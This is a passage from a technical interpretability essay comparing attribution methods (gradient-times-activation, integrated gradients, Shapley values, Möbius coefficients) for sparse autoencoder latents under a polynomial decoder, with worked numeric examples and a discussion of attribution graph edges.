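Here m₀ is the constant w·b, m₁ contains the terms with a single activation, m₂ the squares and products of two, and m₃ the cubes and other products of three. If every activation doubles, m₂ grows fourfold and m₃ eightfold. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions states that for each of these parts

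Σ z_i ∂m_k/∂z_i = k m_k

Gradient-times-activation multiplies each latent by the derivative with respect to that latent. For the term z_1²z_2, this gives 2z_1²z_2 for z_1 and z_1²z_2 for z_2, which add up to three times the original term.

The gradient-times-activation scores of all latents therefore add up to m₁ + 2m₂ + 3m₃, although the readout is m₁ + m₂ + m₃ above its value at zero. The scores count each quadratic term twice and each cubic term three times, whether the term is an interaction between latents or the square or cube of a single latent. This is why the curved latent in the previous section received a score of 12 for a contribution of 6.

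Integrated gradients correct for this. At a point αz on the path from zero, the derivative of m_k is α^(k−1) times its value at z, and the integral of α^(k−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/k. Hence

IG_i = Σ (1/k) z_i ∂m_k/∂z_i

with the sum running over the degrees. Within a single term, each latent receives a share equal to its own exponent divided by the degree. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive this rule for polynomials in general. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, arrive at the same rule from Taylor expansions. Of a term z_1²z_2, the first latent gets two thirds and the second one third. Of z_1z_2z_3², the third latent gets half and the others a quarter each.

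For PolySAE the formula becomes quite compact. Write C₁q for column q of C₁, and likewise for C₂ and C₃. Then

IG_i = z_i Σ U_iq (w·C₁q + λ₂ p_q w·C₂q + λ₃ p_q² w·C₃q)

where the sum runs over the columns of U, and the second and third terms exist only for the first 64 of them. This needs neither an integral nor a list of the 134 million pairs. Gradient-times-activation has the same form with an extra factor of 2 in front of the second term and 3 in front of the third.

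### Star and coffee

Suppose that "star" has the activation z_1 = 2, "coffee" has z_2 = 1, and the readout, with invented coefficients, is

r = z_1 + z_2 + 1.5 z_1 z_2

At this code it equals 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The slope for "star" is 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5 and the slope for "coffee" is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. Gradient-times-activation therefore gives 5 and 4, which add up to 9. This is 3 too high because it counts the interaction twice. Integrated gradients divide the interaction equally and give 3.5 and 2.5, which add up to 6. The split is equal even though "star" is twice as active, because both activations have exponent 1 in the interaction term.

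The scores of 5 and 4 are the exact effects of ablating each latent alone, because this readout is linear in each latent when the other is held fixed. Removing "star" lowers the readout from 6 to 1, and removing "coffee" lowers it from 6 to 2. Either removal eliminates the whole interaction, so both scores include all of it. The scores are wrong only as shares of a total, since they add up to 9 and the readout is 6. Deng and colleagues classify gradient-times-activation as the first-order part of a Taylor expansion. In this example, the first-order part gives a drop of 9 when both latents go to zero, and the second-order part reduces that drop by 3.

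The two methods can also disagree about the sign of a latent's attribution. If the interaction coefficient is −1.5, the readout is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The slopes at the code are −0.5 and −2, so gradient-times-activation gives −1 for "star" and −2 for "coffee". Integrated gradients give 0.5 and −0.5. "Star" therefore appears to suppress the output under gradient-times-activation but to promote it under integrated gradients.

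Both signs are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient-times-activation is negative for "star" because a small increase in "star" at the actual code lowers the readout. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from zero. For "star" that slope is 1 − 1.5α, which is positive for the first two thirds of the path and positive on average. With only pairwise products, the two methods disagree in sign whenever a latent's interactions oppose its linear part and are between one and two times as large. For "star" the linear part is 2 and the interaction is −3, so the signs disagree. For "coffee" they are 1 and −3, so both methods give a negative score. An analyst who labels latents as promoting or suppressing an output would need to say which score they used.

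### The baseline moves credit between latents

With a linear decoder, the integrated-gradients score of a latent is (z_i − z⁰_i)(w·d_i), which depends on that latent's own baseline but not on the baselines of other latents. When latents interact, the score depends on those other baselines too.

With the coefficient back at 1.5 and a baseline of (0, 0.5), "coffee" starts at half its final activation. It averages 0.75 along the path, so the average slope for "star" is 1 + 1.5 × 0.75 = 2.125 and the score for "star" is 2 × 2.125 = 4.25. "Star" averages 1, so the score for "coffee" is 0.5 × (1 + 1.5 × 1) = 1.25. The score for "star" has risen by 0.75, even though its own baseline has not changed.

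| Baseline (star, coffee) | Readout at baseline | Score of star | Score of coffee | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 5 |

The latent "star" receives 1.5 of the product term's 3 units with the first baseline, 2.25 with the second and all 3 with the third. If the baseline already contains some "coffee", part of the interaction becomes an effect of "star" alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a pure interaction relative to the baseline, as a part of the function that is zero when any of its inputs has its baseline value. By this definition, the interaction is 3 units with baseline (0, 0) but only 1.5 with baseline (0, 0.5).

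Baselines other than zero are common in practice. Marks and colleagues compare two prompts, so the second prompt's code serves as the baseline. The row for (0, 0.5) could describe a second prompt that mentions coffee in passing but not a star. Comparing the same Starbucks sentence with two different second prompts would then give "star" two different scores, even if "star" is inactive in both of those prompts.

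Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a hyperparameter whose choice carries assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing. For a sparse code, the all-zero vector is the natural candidate because zero already means that a latent is off. But with this baseline, an inactive latent always gets an attribution of zero, however much its absence matters. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem in images, where a black baseline gives little credit to black pixels even when they form the object in the picture.

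The average code over a dataset is another option, but it isn't sparse, because every latent that is sometimes active has a small positive average. A polynomial decoder would compute products from thousands of these latents at once, which presumably never happened in training.

### A latent that traces a circle

Gradient-times-activation can give misleading scores even when latents don't interact. Suppose one latent θ represents the day of the week and contributes the vector (cos θ, sin θ), and the readout r is the second coordinate, sin θ. At θ = π/2 the readout is 1, but the slope is cos(π/2) = 0, so gradient-times-activation gives a score of zero to the only latent that has any effect. At θ = 3π/4 the readout is about 0.71, but the score is −1.67. Integrated gradients from θ = 0 give 1 and 0.71, which match the readout at both points.

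Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar example to argue against gradients as attributions. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole change. Their function is flat there because it saturates, whereas a latent on a circle passes through flat points twice in every revolution for any linear readout of its plane.

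Integrated gradients give the right total here, but that total is the change in the readout from θ = 0 to θ = π/2, and θ = 0 also represents a day, perhaps Monday, at the point (1, 0) on the circle. The score therefore explains why the readout for this day differs from the readout for Monday. If the readout is instead the other coordinate, r = cos θ, it is 0 at θ = π/2, the same as when no day is present. Integrated gradients nevertheless give −1, because the readout for Monday is 1. Defining the contribution at exactly θ = 0 to be zero would only bring back the jump described in the previous section.

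A second latent for the strength of the concept would supply a proper off state. The contribution would then be A(cos θ, sin θ), with A = 0 when no day is present. But A now multiplies functions of θ, so the two latents interact. For r = A sin θ at A = 1 and θ = π/2, integrated gradients from (0, 0) assign 2/π ≈ 0.64 to the strength and the remaining 0.36 to the angle. This split depends on which day the designer chose as the zero angle. If angles were measured from the current day instead of from Monday, the strength would receive 1 and the angle 0. A single score for the whole block, as with the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues, avoids the split.

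### How many gradients are enough

Software usually approximates the integral by averaging gradients at several points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into n equal steps and use the gradient at the end of each, at α = 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. For a degree-two term, the gradient grows in proportion to α, so its value at the end of each step is larger than its average over that step. The approximate integral is therefore (n + 1)/(2n) instead of 1/2.

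| Steps | Overstatement of degree-two terms | Overstatement of degree-three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 7.6% |

The first row is gradient-times-activation, which is the same sum with one step. With five steps, the scores for "star" and "coffee" are 3.8 and 2.8, which add up to 6.6 instead of 6.

When the readout is linear in the reconstruction and the decoder is quadratic, a single gradient evaluated at α = 1/2 removes the error. The gradient changes linearly as α goes from 0 to 1, so its average equals its value at the midpoint. For "star" and "coffee", the slopes at that midpoint, (1, 0.5), are 1.75 and 2.5, and multiplying them by the activations gives attributions of 3.5 and 2.5.

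With a cubic decoder such as PolySAE, the gradient is quadratic in α. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with n points integrates any polynomial up to degree 2n − 1 exactly, so two points are enough: α ≈ 0.211 and α ≈ 0.789, with equal weights. Both recipes also work for baselines other than zero. An exact score for PolySAE therefore takes two gradient evaluations, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were enough to come within 5% in ordinary networks.

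They also advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the readout. This check is useful, but it can miss errors of opposite sign because they cancel in the sum. For example, if we add a third latent, "galaxy", with activation 1, a linear coefficient of 1 and an interaction of −1.5 with "star", the two interactions, 3 and −3, cancel and the readout is 4. Gradient-times-activation gives 2, 4 and −2, which also add up to 4, but the correct integrated gradients are 2, 2.5 and −0.5.

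*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated gradients to measure connections between layers, but takes only one gradient, at α = 1. This shortcut is exact for a ReLU layer with its biases turned into an extra input, because scaling all inputs together never switches a ReLU on or off. The gradient is therefore the same along the whole path from zero, and the layer has degree one in Euler's terms. Applied to a polynomial decoder, the same code would return gradient-times-activation, with its double and triple counting, instead of integrated gradients.

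### Nonlinear readouts

These recipes are exact only if the readout is linear in the reconstruction. A later latent's pre-activation meets this condition if attention patterns and normalisation are held constant. The latent's activation does not, and neither does a logit separated from the reconstruction by further layers.

Suppose that the later latent has the activation ReLU(z_1 + z_2 + 1.5 z_1 z_2 − 4), which is 2 at the code (2, 1). On the path from zero, the ReLU stays off until α ≈ 0.76, so the midpoint rule gives scores of zero. The two-point Gauss–Legendre rule gives scores that add up to 3.9. With enough points, the scores converge to 1.12 for "star" and 0.88 for "coffee". Integrated gradients therefore remain complete, but they no longer split each term in proportion to its exponents. Gradient-times-activation still gives 5 and 4, although the readout is 2.

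Completeness requires a readout without jumps. If the later latent used JumpReLU with a threshold of 4, its activation would jump from 0 to 4 at the threshold and reach 6 at this code. The gradients account only for the rise from 4 to 6, so the scores add up to 2. Integrated gradients can also be undefined when the path runs along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of the maximum of two inputs that rise together from 0 to 1.

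A nonlinear readout also makes the source of an interaction harder to identify. ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 2.5) is 0.5 at the code (2, 1) and 0 with either latent alone, so the latents interact even though their contributions to the pre-activation add. If the decoder also contains products of latents, the scores mix interactions from the products with interactions from the readout. Computing the scores at the pre-activation separates the two sources.

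### The case for integrated gradients

Several scores are possible, so researchers have looked for principles to choose among them. Sundararajan and colleagues begin with two. If the input and the baseline differ in one variable and produce different outputs, that variable must receive a nonzero score. Two networks that compute the same function must also receive the same scores, even if their internals differ. Gradients violate the first principle, as the flat ReLU shows. Under the second, PolySAE's scores cannot depend on whether the software stores the pair dictionary or computes it from U.

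Adding completeness and two further requirements limits which methods qualify. Variables that the function ignores must score zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of functions must be the same weighted sum of their scores. A theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, shows that the remaining methods all integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Integrated gradients use the straight line, which is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that averages over several paths can also treat them alike. Sundararajan and colleagues concede this for a method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which variables can change. For the minimum of two inputs, with a zero baseline and values of 1 and 3, integrated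 gradients give all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

Bushnaq and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a fifth requirement to settle the matter. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post that accompanied their work, explains that if a layer's coordinates are rotated until the activation vector lies along one axis, that coordinate should receive all the credit, because the others are zero. Only the straight path guarantees this. The post justifies the requirement by arguing that hidden layers have no preferred coordinates, so anything that matters to the computation should look the same in any coordinates.

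That reason to prefer the straight path is much weaker for a sparse code, because its coordinates are latents trained so that few are active at once. Rotating the code would mix "star" with thousands of unrelated latents and destroy the sparsity that made the dictionary useful. The requirement does make sense within a block of a block-sparse featurizer, where the axes are arbitrary.

The experiments of Bushnaq and colleagues provide little evidence about this choice. They rotated and rescaled activations so that neighbouring layers would have few strong connections, then drew graphs whose edges were computed with integrated gradients. In a small image classifier, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. Ordinary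 principal components did almost as well, and they couldn't make sense of most of the graph. They suspect the problem is the assumption that a language model has no more features than dimensions. Sparse dictionaries don't make this assumption.

### What a share means

Completeness is the clearest difference between integrated gradients and gradient-times-activation, and also the most disputed. A commenter on the Apollo post argued that attribution doesn't need completeness and cannot sensibly have it, and saw no reason to care about derivatives near the baseline. A co-author replied that scores without some bound of this kind hardly seem like attributions, but was not very confident about this. Apollo Research also had no principled way to choose the baseline.

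Even if we accept completeness, it fixes only the sum of the scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that it requires the shares of each pure interaction to add up to one but doesn't determine the individual shares. For "star" and "coffee", scores of 5 and 1, or of 2 and 4, satisfy completeness as well as 3.5 and 2.5 do, because each pair adds up to 6.

The uniqueness theorems move this freedom into the choice of axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that four different sets of axioms each lead to integrated gradients. In one approach, they assume that credit for a product is divided in proportion to the exponents, then extend this rule to other functions by continuity. They defend the rule with the term z_1¹⁰⁰z_2, where giving z_1 100/101 of the credit seems fairer than giving each variable half. In PolySAE,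 no exponent exceeds three, and both rules divide credit equally for a product of two different latents.

The exponents also depend on how the dictionary measures a latent. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists invariance to shifting and stretching the inputs among the method's axioms, so doubling the scale of "star" and halving its coefficients does not change the scores. A nonlinear change of scale can change them. Suppose the dictionary stored the square root of the "star" activation and the decoder squared it. Every reconstruction would be the same, but the interaction would contain "star" with exponent two. "Star" would then receive two thirds of the interaction, and the scores would change from 3.5 and 2.5 to 4 and 2.

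Keeping the interaction as a separate entry avoids dividing it between the latents and gives 2 for "star", 1 for "coffee" and 3 for the pair. Some interaction scores still divide it. Integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients twice, assign half of the product to the pair and a quarter to each latent, giving 2.75 for "star", 1.75 for "coffee" and 1.5 for the pair. We can also use the entries 2, 1 and 3 to predict that removing "star" lowers the readout by 5 if "coffee" is still active and by 2 if it is not, which we cannot work out from the score of 3.5 alone.

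## When latents interact, does the order of removal decide who gets the credit?

In the running example, "star" adds 2 to the readout on its own, "coffee" adds 1, and the interaction between them adds another 3. Suppose we start from an empty code and switch the latents on one at a time. With "star" first, the readout goes from 0 to 2 to 6, which credits "star" with 2 and "coffee" with 4. With "coffee" first, it goes from 0 to 1 to 6, which credits "coffee" with 1 and "star" with 5. The latent switched on second gets credit for the whole interaction. If we instead remove latents from the full code, the one removed first gets that credit. With a linear decoder, each latent gets the same credit in every order.

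### How far the credit can move

Suppose that a readout has only pairwise interactions. Let a_i be what latent i contributes alone, including any squares or cubes of its own activation, and let I_ij be its interaction with latent j. If we add latent i after a set S of other latents, its credit is

a_i + Σ I_ij

where the sum runs over the latents j in S. This is largest when S contains every partner with a positive interaction and no partner with a negative one, and smallest in the opposite case. Both cases occur in some order. For the largest credit, for example, we add the positive partners, then latent i, then everything else. Subtracting the smallest credit from the largest leaves Σ |I_ij|, now summed over all partners. A latent's credit therefore varies across orders by the sum of the absolute values of its interactions.

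For "star" and "coffee", the range is 3. "Galaxy" contributes 1 alone and has an interaction of −3 with "star". When "galaxy" is included again, the credit for "star" is 5 if only "coffee" precedes it and −1 if only "galaxy" does, a range of 6. The two interactions cancel in an average, so a single score for "star" would be the same as if it had no interactions.

Many weak interactions can make a latent's credit vary as much as a few strong ones. With 64 active latents, each has 63 partners, so if every interaction were 2% as large as the latent's own contribution, its credit could vary by 126% of that contribution. When three or more latents interact jointly, the sum of the interactions' absolute values is only an upper bound on this variation, because a positive interaction may never appear without a negative one that cancels part of it.

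### Averaging over orders

The *Shapley value* averages a latent's credit over all orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes it as a feature's expected credit when features are added one by one in a random order and each is credited with the resulting change in the output. Two latents have only two orders, so "star" gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and "coffee" gets (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. These are also the integrated-gradients scores from a zero baseline.

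The two methods agree for every quadratic decoder with a linear readout. In a random order, any given partner comes before latent i half of the time, so the Shapley value is

a_i + ½ Σ I_ij

Integrated gradients give latent i the same total, which consists of all of its own linear and squared terms and half of every product with another latent.

The Shapley value of latent i is the mean of two measurements. Adding the latent to an empty code changes the readout by a_i, and removing it from the full code changes the readout by a_i + Σ I_ij. The second measurement is zero ablation, so a researcher who has already ablated each latent individually needs only one more run per latent.

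Software for Shapley values relies on the same symmetry. The shap library first samples the subsets that contain a single feature or all features but one. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that these 2p subsets of p features are enough to allocate interactions correctly if no interaction involves more than two features. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that one order and its reverse are also enough. Each partner precedes latent i in one of the two orders, so averaging latent i's credit over both gives it half of every interaction. For 64 active latents, this takes 128 evaluations of the readout, whereas the full definition averages over about 10⁸⁹ orders. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), if KernelSHAP samples each subset together with its complement, its estimates are the same as those of a regression that includes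 a term for every pair.

These shortcuts fail for three-way interactions. Suppose three latents contribute nothing alone or in pairs but 6 together. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of 2. Averaging a latent's effect when added alone (0) with its effect when removed from the full code (6) gives each latent 3, for a total of 9 instead of 6. Averaging over one order and its reverse gives 3 to the first and last latents and 0 to the middle one. Those credits add up to 6, but they depend on the order chosen. PolySAE has three-way terms, so neither shortcut is exact for it.

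### Where Shapley values and integrated gradients part

If we replace the product in the running example with 0.75 z_1² z_2, the new term also equals 3 at the code (2, 1). The readout is still 6 with both latents, 2 with only "star" and 1 with only "coffee", so the Shapley values remain 3.5 and 2.5. Integrated gradients divide the 3 units in proportion to the exponents, with 2 going to "star" and 1 to "coffee", so the scores become 4 and 2.

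The difference comes from how each method treats activations between zero and their full values. Integrated gradients scale down all activations together, so at a fraction α of the full code, the new term equals 3α³. Shapley values use only codes in which each latent has either its full activation or zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues, building on a result by Guillermo Owen, show that we can also write the Shapley value as an integral of gradients if we replace the readout by its average when each latent is present with probability α. Both latents are present with probability α², so the term averages 3α² and the two latents share it equally. The two methods agree on products of any number of different latents. They also agree on a square or cube of a single latent, because that latent gets all the credit. They differ only on terms that multiply one latent by a power of another.

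Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ when the readout is nonlinear. For the later latent ReLU(z_1 + z_2 + 1.5 z_1 z_2 − 4), integrated gradients gave z_1 and z_2 credits of 1.12 and 0.88. Neither z_1 nor z_2 alone reaches the threshold, so their Shapley values are both 1.

For PolySAE, the difference has a closed form. No known publication applies Shapley values to a polynomial dictionary decoder, so the formula has to come from the definitions. Write u_iq = U_iq z_i for latent i's part of channel q, p_q for the sum of these parts over all latents, and s_q for the sum of their squares. The Shapley value with a linear readout is then

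IG_i + ½ λ₃ Σ u_iq (s_q − u_iq p_q) (w·C₃q)

where the sum runs over the 64 channels that carry the cubic terms. The extra part adds up to zero over all latents, as it must if both sets of scores are complete. Neither score requires sampling. On any single term in PolySAE, they differ by at most a sixth of the term's value.

One advantage of the equal split over integrated gradients is that its scores don't depend on whether the dictionary stores an activation or its square root. Shapley's uniqueness theorem shows that only one method satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and a zero score for irrelevant players, but it applies only to games in which each player is either present or absent. When methods can also use intermediate activations, others satisfy these axioms too, including integrated gradients.

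### Leaving the interaction undivided

The entries 2, 1 and 3, which leave the interaction undivided, are an example of a general decomposition. Let v(S) be the readout when the latents in S have their actual activations and all others are zero. The *Möbius coefficient* of S, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself. For "star" and "coffee" together, this gives 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3. To recover the readout for any set of latents, we add the coefficients of all its subsets. The coefficients therefore predict the result of every possible ablation, in any order. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the members of its set.

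Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only full account of interactions that satisfies four conditions. The entries must be complete, and a set that contains an irrelevant variable must score zero. Adding a function for which a set scores zero must not change that set's score. Finally, a set must score zero if its members have no effect while every other variable is at its baseline.

Computing the coefficients is usually expensive because n latents have 2ⁿ subsets. A polynomial decoder avoids this cost. For PolySAE, the dictionaries that Koromilas and colleagues describe already gave us the vector that a latent contributes alone and the interaction term of a pair. With a linear readout, the dot products of w with these vectors are the coefficients m(i) and m(i, j). For three different latents, the coefficient is

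m(i, j, k) = 6λ₃ z_i z_j z_k (w·Γ_ijk)

All larger sets have a coefficient of zero, as does any set containing an inactive latent. The coefficients are exact, and calculating them requires the trained weights and the code but no ablations.

Two other methods shorten the list by reporting only sets up to a chosen size. The *Shapley–Taylor index* of order 2 gives each single latent its Möbius coefficient. For each pair, it averages the interaction term over random orders, measured with the latents that precede both members present. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines the scores as the coefficients of the polynomial that best predicts the output for all subsets, subject to an exact fit for the empty and the full set. Both methods assign 3 to the pair in the example, 2 to "star" and 1 to "coffee". They return the Möbius coefficients whenever no interaction involves more latents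 than the chosen order.

They disagree once a larger interaction has to go somewhere. For the three latents that contribute 6 only when all are active, their definitions give these scores:

| Method | Each latent | Each pair | The triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 2 | – | – | 6 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1 | 3 | – | 6 |

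With two of the three latents active, the correct readout is 0, but the Shapley–Taylor scores predict 2 and Faith-Shap predicts 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. With one latent active, the correct readout is also 0, which Shapley–Taylor predicts, while Faith-Shap predicts −1. Faith-Shap has the smaller squared error overall, but only by assigning each latent an individual contribution of −1, when each latent alone contributes 0.

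Tsai and colleagues give an example in which Shapley–Taylor does worse than Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.2 through friction. The payoff is zero for one person alone, and also for all eleven together because friction cancels their contributions, so every Shapley–Taylor score of order 2 is zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 that generated the payoffs. We need neither compromise for PolySAE, since we can calculate the triples directly.

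### How long would the list be?

With 64 active latents, an exact account of one PolySAE readout can have 43,744 entries, counting single latents, pairs and triples, whereas Shapley values or integrated gradients give only 64. A single score for each latent is easy to rank and read, but it depends on a convention for dividing interactions. The full list avoids that convention but is too long to read. One compromise is to report each latent's score with its range across removal orders, since the convention hardly matters when that range is small.

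Another reply is that most interactions may be negligible. The best evidence comes from inputs to language models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks random subsets of the words, sentences or image patches in an input and records the model's output. It then fits boosted decision trees to these results and extracts the important interactions from the trees. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images, about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of longer lists of coefficients. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs on masked inputs roughly 15 to 25% better than methods that give each feature a single score. It needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method that also assumes sparse interactions.

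ProxySPEX is efficient because it exploits a hierarchy among interactions. When Butler and colleagues removed one member from a large interaction, the remaining set was also among the largest interactions more than 80% of the time. Part of this pattern may come from measuring interactions with Fourier coefficients, which compare outputs for odd and even numbers of present features, averaged over all subsets. In the three-latent example, the single Möbius coefficient of 6 becomes eight Fourier coefficients of size 0.75, one for each subset, so a pure three-way interaction looks perfectly hierarchical. For the same reason, a function with few nonzero Fourier coefficients can have many nonzero Möbius coefficients, and vice versa.

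Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, counted interactions in image classifiers with a measure closer to Möbius coefficients. They found about 22 interactions with a noticeable effect for each handwritten digit and about 46 for each small colour photograph. To keep the calculation feasible, they considered only a few patches in each image. They also divided the output between two kinds of interaction in the way that made the list of interactions shortest.

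These results make a short list of interactions plausible for a dictionary but do not establish it. The interactions in both studies are between inputs and pass through a whole network, whereas PolySAE's are between latents in one decoder. Every pair of latents there shares the same 64 channels, and no training penalty removes weak interactions. Omitting many small terms can also cause a large error. If all 2,016 pairs had an interaction of 0.005, each would seem too small to list, but together they would add about 10 to the readout.

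One could easily test this on PolySAE by calculating all 43,744 coefficients for a code, keeping the largest few hundred and checking how well they predict the readout after random groups of latents are switched off. No known publication reports this test. ProxySPEX would be more useful for a decoder with several hidden layers, which has no formula for its interactions. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for n features, which would mean 768 to 3,072 decoder runs for 64 active latents.

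PolySAE also gives a different kind of short list, with 128 terms that account exactly for everything beyond the linear part. The quadratic part contributes λ₂ p_q² (w·C₂q) through each of 64 channels, and the cubic part contributes 64 similar terms. But each channel mixes many latents, so someone would have to find out what the channels mean before interpreting the list.

### Redundant latents

Interactions can also be negative when two latents are redundant. Suppose either latent alone raises the readout by 3 and adding the other raises it no further. The Möbius coefficients are 3 for each latent and −3 for the pair. The latent added first gets all the credit, while the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives each 1.5. Removing either latent alone from the full code changes nothing, so zero ablation gives both a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the readout by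 3. A circuit method that discards nodes with small ablation effects would therefore drop the two latents responsible for the output.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) reports candidates for such pairs in ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Two latents in one layer respond to text about current states or ongoing actions. When either was active, a latent for the word "currently" in the next layer was active at least 99.9% of the time, which resembles an OR gate. Other combinations resembled AND gates. For example, a latent for Estonia was active almost only when two particular latents in the previous layer were both active. These correlations were only weakly related to the causal effects measured by ablation, but they suggest that redundancy would be a problem for single ablations even with a linear decoder.

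Redundancy also makes the list of Möbius coefficients longer. If any one of n latents is enough, every nonempty subset has a nonzero coefficient, with signs that alternate by subset size, so five redundant latents need 31 entries. Cheng and colleagues reduce this to one entry by adding *OR interactions*, which take effect when at least one member of a set is present.

### Order in the encoder

Some dictionaries depend on order for a different reason. Their encoder uses *matching pursuit*, which chooses latents one after another. It starts with the whole activation as its residual, selects the dictionary direction that best matches the residual, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses this encoder to find features arranged in a hierarchy, and a fixed number of steps limits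 how many latents can be active.

The earlier linear decoder has d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and bias (1, 0). For the activation (5.2, 1.6), subtracting the bias leaves (4.2, 1.6). This has a dot product of 4.2 with d_1 and 3.8 with d_2, so the encoder selects d_1 first and leaves a residual of (0, 1.6). The second latent then gets an activation of 1.28. If we forced the encoder to start with d_2, the activations would be 1.92 for d_1 and 3.8 for d_2. With the readout vector w = (1, 3), the two latents' scores would change from 4.2 and 3.84 to 1.92 and 11.4, and the reconstruction error's contribution would change to keep the total the same.

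The order of selection thus affects which code the decoder receives. But the reconstruction is still a plain sum, so once the code is fixed, the order of removal doesn't matter and Shapley values agree with the other scores. We need the order of selection only to explain why the second latent has an activation of 1.28, since that value depends on the latent the encoder selected before it.

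## What becomes of the edges of an attribution graph?

In a standard attribution graph, an edge is the source latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with a vector w. This w is the target's encoder vector, traced back through the frozen attention and normalisation layers to the place where the decoder adds its output. A nonlinear decoder has no fixed direction to put into this formula. The obvious substitute is the derivative of the reconstruction at the current code:

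A_st = z_s (w · ∂x̂/∂z_s)

With a linear decoder, the derivative is the decoder direction, so the edge is the usual one. With PolySAE, the formula becomes

A_st = z_s Σ U_sq (w·C₁q + 2λ₂ p_q w·C₂q + 3λ₃ p_q² w·C₃q)

where the sum runs over the columns of U. On GPT-2 Small, only the first 64 columns have the second and third terms. For the three larger models, Koromilas and colleagues used 128.

PolySAE reconstructs the residual stream, so building the usual kind of attribution graph would first require a transcoder with the same decoder. No known publication describes such a transcoder.

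### What the new edges lose

If the readout of the running example, z_1 + z_2 + 1.5 z_1 z_2, is the pre-activation of a later latent for Starbucks, the virtual weight from "star" to this latent is 1 + 1.5 z_2. The weight is 1 when "coffee" is inactive, 2.5 when its activation is 1, and 4 when its activation is 2. If the interaction coefficient were −1.5, the weight would turn negative once the activation of "coffee" exceeded two thirds. In PolySAE, the rest of the code affects a virtual weight only through the 64 channel values p_q, but every active latent can contribute to those values.

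The edge invariance that Ge and colleagues describe therefore fails. A latent that drives a later latent on one prompt may suppress it on another, even if the earlier latent's activation and the attention patterns are the same on both.

The edges into a latent also no longer add up to its pre-activation. The pre-activation is 6, but the edges from "star" and "coffee" are 5 and 4, which add up to 9 because both include the product. A researcher therefore can no longer use the graph to calculate how much of an output a pruned circuit explains.

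A nonlinear decoder also makes averages over many prompts harder to interpret. To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic such as the source's average activation over tokens where the target is active. Dividing the product by that statistic recovers the weight. With a nonlinear decoder, the weight varies from token to token, so it can't be factored out of the average.

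Suppose that "star" has an activation of 2 whenever it is active. In astronomy articles, "coffee" is never active, so the average virtual weight from "star" to the Starbucks latent is 1. In business news, "coffee" has an activation of 1 on half of the tokens where "star" is active, and the average is 1.75. The connection looks 75% stronger in business news, even though the network and the dictionary are the same.

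### Freezing the decoder

One can freeze the decoder at its tangent at the current code, much as attribution graphs freeze attention patterns. Each latent then has a fixed slope on that prompt, and computing the edges still takes only one backward pass per target. The tangent doesn't pass through the origin, so the graph needs an extra node for its intercept. In the example, the edges of 5 and 4 and the intercept of −3 add up to 6.

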